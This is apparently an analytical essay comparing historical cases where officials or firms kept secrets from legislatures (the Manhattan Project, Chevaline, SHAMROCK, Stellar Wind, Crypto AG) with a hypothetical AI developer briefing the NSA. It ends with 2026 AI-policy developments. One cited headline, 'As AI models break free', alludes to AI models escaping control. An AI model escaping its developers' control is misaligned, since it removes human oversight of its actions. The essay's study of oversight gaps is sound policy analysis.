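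Rayburn told a historian that he once came upon one of the seven members talking to a reporter, and that the member looked guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. This is Rayburn's own account, and it flatters him. If it is true, one of seven carefully chosen members of Congress could not keep quiet about the bomb, which supports the officials who had wanted to tell so few.

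### Legislators who asked

Other members, those on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, knew that a large secret project existed and that it explained the War Department's large requests for money, but they did not officially know what it was. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Stimson on 25 February 1945, in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), that the department had sometimes mentioned the project to the subcommittee "in a general way" when it asked for new money. Patterson and Marshall had both testified about it off the record.

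Members of Congress also heard about the project, at least as rumours, from their constituents. About 120,000 people were working at the various sites, the department was struggling to recruit more, and there were stories of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members over the cost and over their inability to learn anything officially.

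Two months later, Groves described the same people as "most cooperative" in accepting that military security prevented an answer. Both men were writing to Stimson, but Patterson's version is more believable because he was asking for a decision about an angry congressman, while Groves was preparing material for the new president's briefing.

Harry Truman, the new president, had himself asked about the project when he was a senator from Missouri. In 1943 he chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. Its investigators came across a plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project was building reactors to make plutonium, and Truman asked the plant's managers to testify. On 17 June 1943 Stimson telephoned him and said the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman replied that he did not need to hear another word, according to the HISTORY.com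 Editors (2009), in *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant*.

Truman sounds satisfied in that account, but his committee did not stay satisfied. According to Patterson's memorandum, the committee at one time "made up its mind" to visit Pasco, the department refused, and Stimson and the committee exchanged letters about it. The committee had the power to investigate war contracts and a good record of saving money. It gave way because its chairman trusted the Secretary of War. He could not find out whether the secret justified the spending, and a department hiding an ordinary scandal could have made the same telephone call.

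Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, was harder to put off. He toured Army sites at his own expense, looking for waste. He became suspicious of Oak Ridge, the project's uranium town in Tennessee, because it was the site he was not allowed to enter. Early in 1944 he insisted on a visit, but Patterson talked him out of it. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson. His letter, collected in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, shows how much had leaked. Engel had heard that scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom", and that "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year". He thought these claims far-fetched, and he threatened to oppose the department's budget and air the rumours in public unless it told him more.

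The next day Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two other Republicans on the appropriations committee, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told Engel he had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He told the three that the ablest companies in the country were doing the work, that Bush supported it, and that he did not know what it was. Groves, sitting beside him, knew it in complete detail. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out how the department was spending public money, and threatened to demand an investigation.

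He had timed this well, because the House was due to debate the funds that Wednesday. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested as a compromise that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of its spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, expecting it to satisfy Engel "for the time being". Patterson also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion" to tour the two main sites.

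Engel had asked what the project was for, but the department offered to tell him what the roads cost. This was a real concession, since it would have let him check the stories of waste that had first worried him, but it would not have helped him decide whether the country should be pursuing the project at all. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few other congressmen. Roosevelt had approved the trip, but Edmondson thinks the president died before it took place and Truman had to approve it again. Groves claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought.

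### Truman learns as president

Truman had been vice president for less than three months when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and in that time nobody had told him about the bomb. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941 and had served in the small group that set policy for the project. Roosevelt had given the information to Wallace personally, so it did not pass to Truman with the office.

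Stimson spoke to Truman briefly on the evening Truman took the oath. He and Groves briefed him fully on 25 April. (HISTORY.com gives the 24th, which is the date of Stimson's letter asking for the meeting.) In his memorandum for the meeting, Groves expected the first bomb to be ready about 1 August. So Truman, who alone had the authority to decide whether to use the weapon, had a little over three months to think about it, while Stimson had had more than three years.

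### Secret from Congress but not from Moscow?

People often say that the Manhattan Project was a secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, which is close to the truth about who knew the technical facts. According to the National Constitution Center, the Soviets already knew about the programme and had started one of their own by the time Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given them details of the plutonium bomb's design. At about the time Fuchs was doing this, Engel was trying to find out whether there was any truth to the story about the barrel.

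The project leaked in more ordinary ways too. Its official history, which the government finished declassifying in 2014, counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. The Federation of American Scientists summarised the figures in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into sermons by several Protestant clergymen in the South about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and traced them to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

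The investigators were diligent but missed the most important spies. The official history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes this claim and observes that Soviet agents and sympathisers had in fact penetrated the project effectively. Groves was similarly confident in his memorandum of April 1945. He wrote that the Soviets had been trying to get details since early 1943, and that Army intelligence and the FBI were watching these activities carefully. The department cited this security when it refused to answer legislators, but people inside the project overestimated it and nobody outside could test it.

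Secrecy towards Congress could still serve a purpose even though Soviet spies knew about the project. The spies had no reason to publish what they learned, whereas a debate on the House floor would also have informed Germany and Japan. Project officials hoped to preserve surprise, which a public row would have ruined. Seven members of Congress did know, so it is a slight exaggeration to call the project secret from Congress.

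Officials told so few people because they feared Congress as well as foreign enemies. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably could not have stopped the American project if it had learned of it, but Congress could have, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. Briefing a full committee in closed session would have raised the risk of a leak only modestly, but it would have considerably raised the risk that legislators would oppose the project.

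### A promise Congress had not seen

Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement on the bomb at Quebec in August 1943 without telling Congress, whose ignorance caused it problems after the war. According to Groves, the terms included a promise that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use. When discussing a later agreement with Churchill on buying uranium, Groves assured Stimson that the Constitution, the courts and long usage clearly allowed a president to make such arrangements alone, but no court had the chance to rule on the question.

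In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control, created a joint committee to oversee it, and cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information with other countries. Most members did not know that the United States had agreed in writing to cooperate closely with Britain. Leading senators learned the agreement's terms in 1947 and were appalled by the British veto. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, later told Churchill that he would not have introduced it if he had seen the agreement. Officials could have shown it to him at any time after Japan surrendered, since they no longer needed secrecy to surprise an enemy.

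### Attlee's committee

The act helped persuade British ministers that they would need their own bomb. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, had been Churchill's deputy for three years. Churchill had told him very little about the project, so his position was much like Truman's. Attlee then handled the matter much as Churchill had.

A British government usually controls a majority in Parliament, so the Cabinet is generally the first body able to object to a prime minister's plan. Attlee avoided it by taking atomic questions to a small committee of ministers, known only as GEN 75. At a meeting in October 1946, Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that the country could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, insisted that Britain must have the bomb whatever it cost.

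On 8 January 1947 six ministers met as a new committee, GEN 163, and decided to develop the weapon. They were Attlee, Bevin, Herbert Morrison, Lord Addison, A. V. Alexander and John Wilmot. Dalton and Cripps, the two ministers most likely to object to the cost, were not there, and the full Cabinet did not discuss the decision. Attlee said many years later that he had thought some of his Cabinet colleagues were not fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind.

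Parliament was told sixteen months later, and told very little. On 12 May 1948 Alexander, the Minister of Defence, said in answer to a question in the House of Commons that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones. Asked for more detail, he said that giving it would not be in the public interest. His statement was true and made in the proper place, but it attracted little attention. Even a member who heard it could not have found the programme in the spending plans that the Commons voted on. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was astonished to learn that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the bomb without Parliament realising. Britain tested the weapon in October 1952.

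Attlee's case for secrecy was weaker than Roosevelt's. Britain was at peace, and Hiroshima had shown that atomic bombs worked. The Soviet Union would have gained little from learning that Britain wanted one. Attlee could reasonably keep the designs and production figures secret, but the decision in principle to become a nuclear power was one for Parliament to debate.

### Chevaline

British governments of both parties later kept another nuclear weapons programme, Chevaline, from Parliament for longer. In the 1960s Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States, fitted them with its own warheads and deployed them on submarines. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow that might shoot the warheads down, and Chevaline was meant to get past them with hardened warheads and many decoys. Edward Heath's Conservative government began developing it in the early 1970s. Harold Wilson's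 Labour government continued it after 1974, as did James Callaghan's, and in each case a handful of ministers handled it.

The Commons approved the defence budget every year without a line that identified Chevaline. On 24 January 1980 the Conservative Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, announced the programme's name, purpose and cost of about £1,000 million. The original estimate had been £175 million at 1972 prices. Severe inflation in the 1970s accounts for much of the difference, but the cost had also risen steeply in real terms.

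One argument for secrecy was that announcing improvements to Britain's warheads would have implied that the existing ones might not reach Moscow. But secrecy was also convenient for Labour ministers, whose party had told voters in 1974 that it would not move to a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could say that Chevaline only improved an old generation. Many of their own backbenchers would have disagreed, but they had no chance to do so because the programme was secret.

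In 1982 the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the Ministry of Defence for never having told Parliament about Chevaline's rising costs. The ministry then began giving the committee regular statements on its largest projects. By that time, about a decade after the spending began, the first Chevaline missiles were going to sea, so the change could only improve oversight of later projects.

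### How far this resembles a private AI developer

The AI Futures Project's comparison of secret AI development with the Manhattan Project is most apt for what happens inside government once a few officials know. Those officials have reasons to tell legislators as little as possible, and a legislator who suspects something will find it hard to argue with an appeal to security. Chevaline and the 1947 decision show that the same can happen in peacetime.

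The historical comparison works less well for the company's part. The bomb, the British deterrent and Chevaline were state programmes, so officials owned the information and chose what legislators would learn. In the invented case of the AI company and the NSA, the company owns the information, and the six officials may be nearly as dependent on what they are told as Engel was. Stimson could visit any laboratory and read any report, but a cabinet secretary can do that at a private AI company only with its agreement or a legal power to insist.

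Funding may be the most important difference between the bomb project and frontier AI. Congress learned what it did in 1944 and 1945 only because the War Department needed its vote. The project had outgrown the funds that officials could quietly redirect, so they had to go to congressional leaders, and Engel got his meeting because he could contest an appropriation. An AI developer funded by investors and customers never has to go to Congress for money. If Congress knew which agency was keeping the company's secret, it could still threaten that agency's budget.

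The war also made silence much easier. The government ran a censorship office, and the press voluntarily avoided words such as "atomic". A reporter with a single source, facing the Speaker of the House during a world war, had strong reasons to drop the story. Today, no censor stops journalists from publishing what AI companies' employees tell them. But a company can conceal what a system can do without having to hide a town of 78,000 people from the local congressman, as the bomb project did.

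Using the bomb also revealed its existence to everyone. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and within a week the government had published a technical history that any member of Congress could read. A company can use an AI system internally without any such visible event. Chevaline is a closer parallel in this respect, because it was developed for years without the public noticing and became known when a minister decided to announce it.

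## What happened when companies cooperated secretly with one agency?

Three other arrangements are closer to the AI case than the atomic bomb was, because in each an intelligence agency wanted something that private firms had. American telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages after 1945, and American telephone companies did something similar after 2001. A Swiss firm secretly owned by American and German intelligence sold foreign governments cipher machines that its owners knew how to break. Official inquiries later examined all three arrangements.

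### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could see every telegram that entered or left the United States, and they passed useful foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep receiving them in peacetime. On 18 August 1945 its Signal Security Agency, whose work the NSA later inherited, sent two representatives to New York to ask the three companies that carried most of the traffic for access. The fullest account of what followed is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, by the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

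An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to the plan unless the Attorney General ruled it illegal. The Army's men then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only holdout. ITT's president agreed, provided the Attorney General found nothing illegal in the plan, and RCA's president was willing on similar terms.

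The executives had good reason to worry, because the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who transmitted a message by wire to divulge its contents. The chief lawyers of the Army and Navy had approved the plan, but the executives doubted that these opinions would hold up in a civil court. They also feared that the communications workers' union, which often reported minor breaches of the rules, would report this major one. The companies' lawyers all advised them to refuse, but the executives were apparently willing to ignore that advice if the Attorney General would protect them.

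It is unclear whether the Attorney General, Tom Clark, gave the assurance. The committee found no document in which he did, although all three companies were taking part by early October. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA had put themselves in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

In 1947 the companies asked for protection again, this time from the president as well. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, met with ITT and RCA that December, said that he spoke for President Truman, and told them they would not face prosecution. He warned that he could not bind his successors. His successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurances in 1949, and the committee found no sign that the companies ever asked again. The protection ended under Forrestal's terms when Truman left office in January 1953, but the companies kept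 supplying telegrams for another 22 years.

In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress for an amendment that would have given agencies chosen by the president legal authority to obtain foreign governments' messages. Officials told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees about the government's position with the telegraph companies and stressed how secret it was. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter on the Floor". The amendment apparently went no further, and the government carried on without the authority it had sought. One defence official thought the effort had still given the government enough to persuade the companies to keep cooperating.

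### What the companies did not ask

RCA rejected the Army's proposals to tap its lines and to have RCA employees pick out the messages. It agreed instead to hand over paper tapes of all its international traffic, with an unwritten understanding that the Army would select only certain foreign messages. ITT also supplied nearly everything. Western Union was more careful and had its own staff run the microfilm camera, filming only certain foreign traffic. A courier collected the film at about four each morning.

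At first, American customers had some protection because people sorted the paper telegrams by hand, and there were too many to search for particular content. Then RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search the tapes electronically for anything that met its selection criteria. Those criteria came to include "watch lists" of Americans, and by the late 1960s the lists named people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. RCA's switch to tape had allowed a programme for reading foreign governments' telegrams to pick out those of a single American citizen. Nobody renegotiated the arrangement, and in its last two or three years NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month.

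The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages, and no company official could remember asking. In time the companies largely forgot why they were taking part. According to NSA documents, a vice president of Western Union International found the microfilm machine in February 1968, and the company's president told his staff to find out whose it was. The NSA's courier said that he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The agency kept receiving all messages to one foreign country until 1972, when company officials rediscovered the procedure and stopped it.

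Part of the reason was that the companies had few written records. Frank Church, the committee's chairman, said publicly that the companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents (Church Committee, 1975). The government seemed to have records only of the 1947 and 1949 meetings until the NSA produced another file the next spring.

Fewer people inside the government knew about the programme over time, too. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, ran it with the director and one lower-level manager. He testified that, as far as he knew, no president since Truman had been aware of it, which would mean the NSA kept it secret from presidents for about twenty years. He was not sure about the attorneys general. He thought the NSA's director had told one of them, John Mitchell, in 1970, but Mitchell did not remember it.

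Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the telegrams had become less valuable and the risk of exposure had grown. That same month, Church's staff found an allusion to the programme in documents from another inquiry. When they asked the NSA about it in June, officials would not confirm it. In July the agency said the subject was so sensitive that it would tell only Senators Church and John Tower. Newspapers then published parts of the story, and in September the NSA gave the committee its first detailed account.

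The Church Committee called SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. It concluded that taking the telegrams without warrants appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's papers from unreasonable searches. Picking out the messages of people on the watch lists also seemed to break the 1934 Act. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had received purely domestic telegrams or rewarded the companies, which said they had acted out of patriotism.

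The companies' executives then had to testify in Congress, and they appear on the witness list of the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976). The government did not prosecute the companies. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required agencies to get approval from a special court for much of their surveillance inside the United States.

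### Stellar Wind

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The agency could intercept international calls and emails that it linked to terrorism and collect, on a much larger scale, records of who had contacted whom. The programme's cover name was Stellar Wind. The NSA needed the telephone companies' help because the messages and records passed through their equipment.

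Unlike the telegraph firms, the companies received regular letters, which the Senate Intelligence Committee described in a report of October 2007. Each letter stated that the president had authorised the activities, and all but one added that the Attorney General had determined them to be lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, said that the president's counsel had made that determination. It very probably dates from March 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify the programme and the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, signed the authorisation instead. A company lawyer who compared the letters would have noticed that this one did not mention the Attorney General, but the letter did not explain why.

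At least one company declined. A draft history by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, attributes one firm's refusal to concern about corporate liability. The draft identifies companies only by letter, but the firm may well have been Qwest. A lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said in 2006 that Nacchio had turned down a request for customers' call records because the officials had no warrant and seemed unwilling to use any legal process. Whether or not the firm was Qwest, the refusal shows that cooperation was voluntary and that a cautious company could see the danger in 2001 as clearly as ITT's lawyers had in 1945.

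More people outside the executive branch knew about Stellar Wind than about SHAMROCK. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered in 2008 from the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the agencies involved, describes briefings for members of Congress that began on 25 October 2001 with the senior members of the two intelligence committees. There were 49 briefings by January 2007, most of them after the press had revealed the programme. Royce Lamberth, the FISA court's presiding judge, learned of the programme in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, learned of it later that year. The court's other judges did not officially hear of it until January 2006.

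The legislators were in much the same position as the seven who were told about the atomic bomb in 1944. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand and kept a copy of the letter in a safe. He wrote that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing still allowed the administration to say that it had informed Congress.

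John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the early legal opinions on the warrantless surveillance programme largely alone. The inspectors general criticised those opinions, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). A *New York Times* summary, reproduced in the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), adds that the programme's effectiveness was unclear. The reviewers interviewed more than 200 people. But Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft, the former CIA director and a senior aide to Cheney refused to be interviewed, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009).

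The *New York Times* revealed the programme on 16 December 2005. It had held the story for about a year, partly at the administration's request. Customers then filed more than forty lawsuits against the telephone companies, and the government tried to stop the suits by arguing that a trial would expose state secrets.

Congress ended most of these suits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The Act required judges to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The Act did not specify who had to make that determination, so it also covered the letter that relied on the president's counsel. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance was legal. A federal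 judge dismissed the main group of cases in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

The same Act ordered the inspectors general's review, so Congress replaced the lawsuits with an official inquiry as a way of finding out the facts. But the full report went only to agency leaders and congressional committees, who could not discuss it in public because all of it was classified. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced the release of a partly declassified version years later, after the *New York Times* had sued for it.

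### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland from the 1950s, and governments bought them partly because the country was neutral. American and German intelligence took joint ownership of the firm in 1970, and the Germans left at the end of 1993. These facts come from an internal American history that journalists obtained. The GPDel, the small delegation of legislators that oversees the Swiss intelligence service, judged the history authentic in its inquiry report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

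The firm sold both strong and weak machines. American intelligence had designed the weak machines' encryption method so that anyone who knew the design and had enough computing power could break a message in a reasonable time. These machines had no simple back door and did not give away their keys, and customers did not know that anything was wrong. The Americans still had to intercept the messages, but the delegation quotes the *Washington Post* as reporting that tasks that would otherwise have taken months took seconds. As far as the delegation could establish, the Swiss authorities never received a weak machine from Crypto AG.

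In the autumn of 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence discovered who owned the company. It also learned about the weak machines, decided to break their encryption itself, and began collecting technical details and customer lists. After it became a civilian office in 2001, it kept this access only because the Americans agreed, so by then it was a partner in the operation. The head of the service knew, as did one or two of his staff at any one time. According to the delegation, the military commanders above them and the defence ministers did not.

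The secret soon obstructed a police inquiry. In 1994 the federal police were trying to find out who owned Crypto AG. One of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, had come home after nine months in an Iranian prison, lost his job, and helped to set off press reports that foreign intelligence services controlled the firm. The police questioned Bühler and twenty other people connected with the company, but could trace its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with some West German capital. The intelligence service falsely told the police that it had no indication that foreign services were behind the firm. A note from the service in March 1994 also failed to tell the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, who the owners were. The police closed their inquiry in 1995 without learning who owned the firm, although another government office had known all along.

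The overseers in the GPDel did no better, although they followed the police inquiry in 1994 and held hearings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2007 they received a fact sheet correctly stating that many manufacturers deliberately weakened machines for certain customers, that American intelligence was behind this, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. But it did not mention that one of the manufacturers was Swiss or that the Swiss service was already working with the Americans, so a legislator could easily have taken it for general background.

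In 2017 staff tried to give the service's director, Markus Seiler, a written note on the matter, but he refused to accept it. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in June 2019 and shortly afterwards learned that journalists were investigating. He told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, on 19 August. She informed the Federal Council, the seven ministers who govern Switzerland, in early November, and the GPDel later that month. The written review was finished in September, but Amherd did not receive it until February 2020, when the story was already in the newspapers.

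One minister, Villiger, may have known much earlier. According to the American history, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board told him in 1994 who owned the firm. Villiger thought he had probably spoken to the man about the company, but did not remember being told who owned it. The board member denied having known. The delegation could not establish what the two men had said to each other.

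### Who was responsible for the Swiss secret?

The delegation did not find the cooperation itself illegal. Swiss law allowed the service to use a firm jointly with a foreign partner to gather intelligence abroad, and the delegation knew of cases where the results had been very useful. Swissinfo mentions a hostage affair in Libya as an example. The service had also used its knowledge to find and repair weaknesses in Switzerland's own equipment.

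The delegation most strongly criticised the intelligence chiefs who had kept their ministers uninformed. The service had put its relations with the Americans above a criminal investigation by misleading the police, and the delegation held that only politicians could make that choice. Seiler had avoided his responsibility when he refused the note. Because the service had acted by agreement with the Americans, the Swiss authorities also shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The delegation also blamed the Federal Council, whose supervision had allowed others to hide the arrangement for so long. In its summary for the public, Parliament wrote that the government "carries some of the responsibility" (quoted in The Local, 2020).

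The government disagreed in its formal reply, the Swiss Federal Council's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021). It argued that the controls had been adequate and that staff had deliberately evaded them. A regulation already required the service to report all its operations to the minister every year. This is a fair criticism of the staff, but it does little to show that the controls were adequate. Ministers met the service's directors every month, and for 26 years they depended on those directors to raise the subject.

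The inquiry itself ended in a dispute over selective disclosure. A former judge had written a secret report of about 90 pages for the delegation, which offered to show it only to the minister in charge of the service. The Swiss Federal Council replied that it would not look at the report unless all its members, the chancellor and the service's director could read it.

Crypto AG had already split up in 2018, so the companies that took over its business faced most of the consequences. The government suspended two successor firms' general export licences in December 2019, and the police later seized nearly 400 of their devices. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. They assumed the exported machines had been weak, but concluded that the cooperation had been lawful from 2002. Swissinfo reports that Crypto AG had about 400 employees at its peak and that only a handful would have known about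 the spying.

### Why an informal request escapes the checks

Jon Michaels, an American law professor, examined arrangements like these in *All the President's Spies*, a 2008 *California Law Review* article. He argued that American intelligence agencies had come to depend heavily on private companies, and that they often obtained help through informal agreements when the law offered a formal procedure. He suspected that they sometimes did this to avoid oversight.

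A formal demand involves people besides the agency and the company. If the agency applies for a warrant, a judge has to read the application. If it serves a subpoena, the company can challenge it in court. Some laws require the government to tell Congress how many orders it has obtained, and an inspector general can read the paperwork years later. When an executive agrees to help without a formal demand, no judge or committee has to be told, and if nobody writes the agreement down, a later investigator may find no record of it.

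SHAMROCK fits this description almost perfectly. Stellar Wind fits less well, because the companies had a letter for every period. But the letters were requests from the executive branch, based on its own view of the law, and they protected the companies without informing anyone else. The Swiss case shows that the same thing can happen between officials, since Seiler could later say that he had never received the note.

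A formal order does not guarantee that the public will find out. In 2006 the NSA brought its existing collection of Americans' telephone records under FISA court orders, but the public did not learn of this until Snowden leaked one of the orders in 2013. Still, judges had reviewed the collection repeatedly by then, and the leaked order gave opponents something specific to challenge. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on did not authorise the collection.

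AI developers would find informal cooperation easier than the telephone companies did. In 1945 and 2001, the companies' lawyers warned them that they might be breaking the law by handing over other people's messages, and this was the main obstacle. The invented company's executives only described their own system to the NSA in April. That is ordinarily legal, so a lawyer would have had much less reason to object. If an official then asked them to keep quiet, or to pause a line of research as the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do, they could agree without any court or committee hearing of the request.

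### The cases compared

The Manhattan Project appears here for comparison.

| Case | Who knew | Who did not | How long it stayed secret | How it ended | Consequences for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | President, a few senior officials, seven members of Congress | Most of Congress; Truman until he became president | About three years, to August 1945 | The government announced it after Hiroshima | None comparable; companies worked as state contractors |
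| SHAMROCK | NSA leaders, a few company managers, Truman, two committee chairmen in 1948 | Apparently most later presidents; nearly all of Congress; the courts; customers | Almost 30 years, 1945 to 1975 | The Defense Secretary closed it as the risk of exposure grew | Public hearings, no prosecution |
| Stellar Wind | President, some officials, the companies, a few legislators, one judge at a time | Most of Congress, the other FISA judges, customers | Just over four years, from October 2001 | The press revealed it; court orders gradually replaced it | More than forty lawsuits, then immunity |
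| Crypto AG (Swiss side) | Heads of Swiss intelligence and one or two staff | Ministers (one case disputed), police, parliament, most employees | About 26 years, 1993 to 2019 | An internal review and a leaked history | Successor firms lost general export licences; prosecution dropped |

No overseer uncovered the secret through routine supervision in any of the three company cases. The table is not a reliable guide to how long such arrangements usually last or how often companies suffer for them, because it can include only cases that somebody exposed, and those may differ from the ones that stayed hidden. An arrangement that lasts for decades has more chances to leak than one that ends after a year. Records also disappear. An NSA employee held a file on SHAMROCK that reached his superiors only around March 1976, months after Church had described the programme in public. The Swiss service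 destroyed papers from its dealings with foreign partners as late as 2014, and the GPDel considered it lucky that the important files on Crypto AG had survived in a converted military bunker.

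## Why would a developer tell some officials and not others?

The American telegraph and telephone companies helped an agency that had come to them. If the executives in the invented case went to the NSA on their own initiative, they presumably expected to gain something from the agency and to lose something if Congress found out.

### What the developer hopes to gain

Contracts are an obvious motive. A security agency that learns what a system can do may want to buy it, whereas a congressional committee doesn't buy such systems and may ask awkward questions about the sale. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that while companies were discussing secret safety measures with the White House in August 2026, they also pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

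Anthropic's experience shows how much depends on which official a company deals with. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, ten days after the company announced Mythos and about a week before the first briefings of House committee staff. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had a meeting at the White House, he said he had no idea, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026).

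Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Wiles was receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, which helped reopen communication with Anthropic. One of its sources thought Bessent was more reasonable than Hegseth. Whether or not Anthropic intended it, a dangerous capability helped the company regain access to a White House that had sworn off doing business with it.

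A developer may also want protection from regulation, and persuading one influential person is much easier than persuading Congress. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, dropped his opposition after officials cut the period to 30 days. It also reports that developers can plead their case directly with Trump, and that some had made large donations to him or his projects.

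Even a company that declines the order's voluntary testing has a reason to talk to the NSA, because the agency can designate its model anyway (Breaking Defense, 2026). Another reason to talk to officials is that rivals may be doing so too. Shortly before June's export controls on Anthropic, Amazon took its concerns about the company to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. A company that already knew Bessent might have had a chance to give its side first.

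Security agencies can offer help that Congress cannot. In June Trump signed a memorandum telling them to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A company that fears Chinese spies will steal its model weights would like to hear what the NSA knows about those spies. To get that help, it may have to tell the agency which capabilities make the weights worth stealing.

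Companies may also want legal cover, but the executive order provides little. The order, as published in the Federal Register, promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. It does not protect them from lawsuits or antitrust claims, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The telephone companies got much more from their letters and later immunity. A company that briefs the NSA mostly gains the argument that the government knew about the system and did not object.

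Fear of leaks is a better reason to tell only a few people than to tell only one branch of government. Six officials bound by nondisclosure terms are less likely to reveal a trade secret than a whole committee and its staff. But a company could brief two senior legislators as easily as six officials, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both briefed committee staff in classified sessions.

Finally, executives may believe a capability is dangerous and want to warn the people who can protect vulnerable networks. The same briefing can both warn an agency and interest it in a contract, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

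Some developers have less to fear from an informed Congress. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for stricter AI oversight. In late July, Altman met privately with lawmakers to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models, the same week he was due to see Wiles, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

### Why the officials might keep it to themselves

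An official benefits from knowing something that other agencies don't, especially when nobody has settled who is in charge. In the spring, officials discussed having the NSA, the National Cyber Director or the Director of National Intelligence review advanced AI models, according to eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*. By June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reportedly once out of favour, regained a central role by signing the export-control letter to Anthropic.

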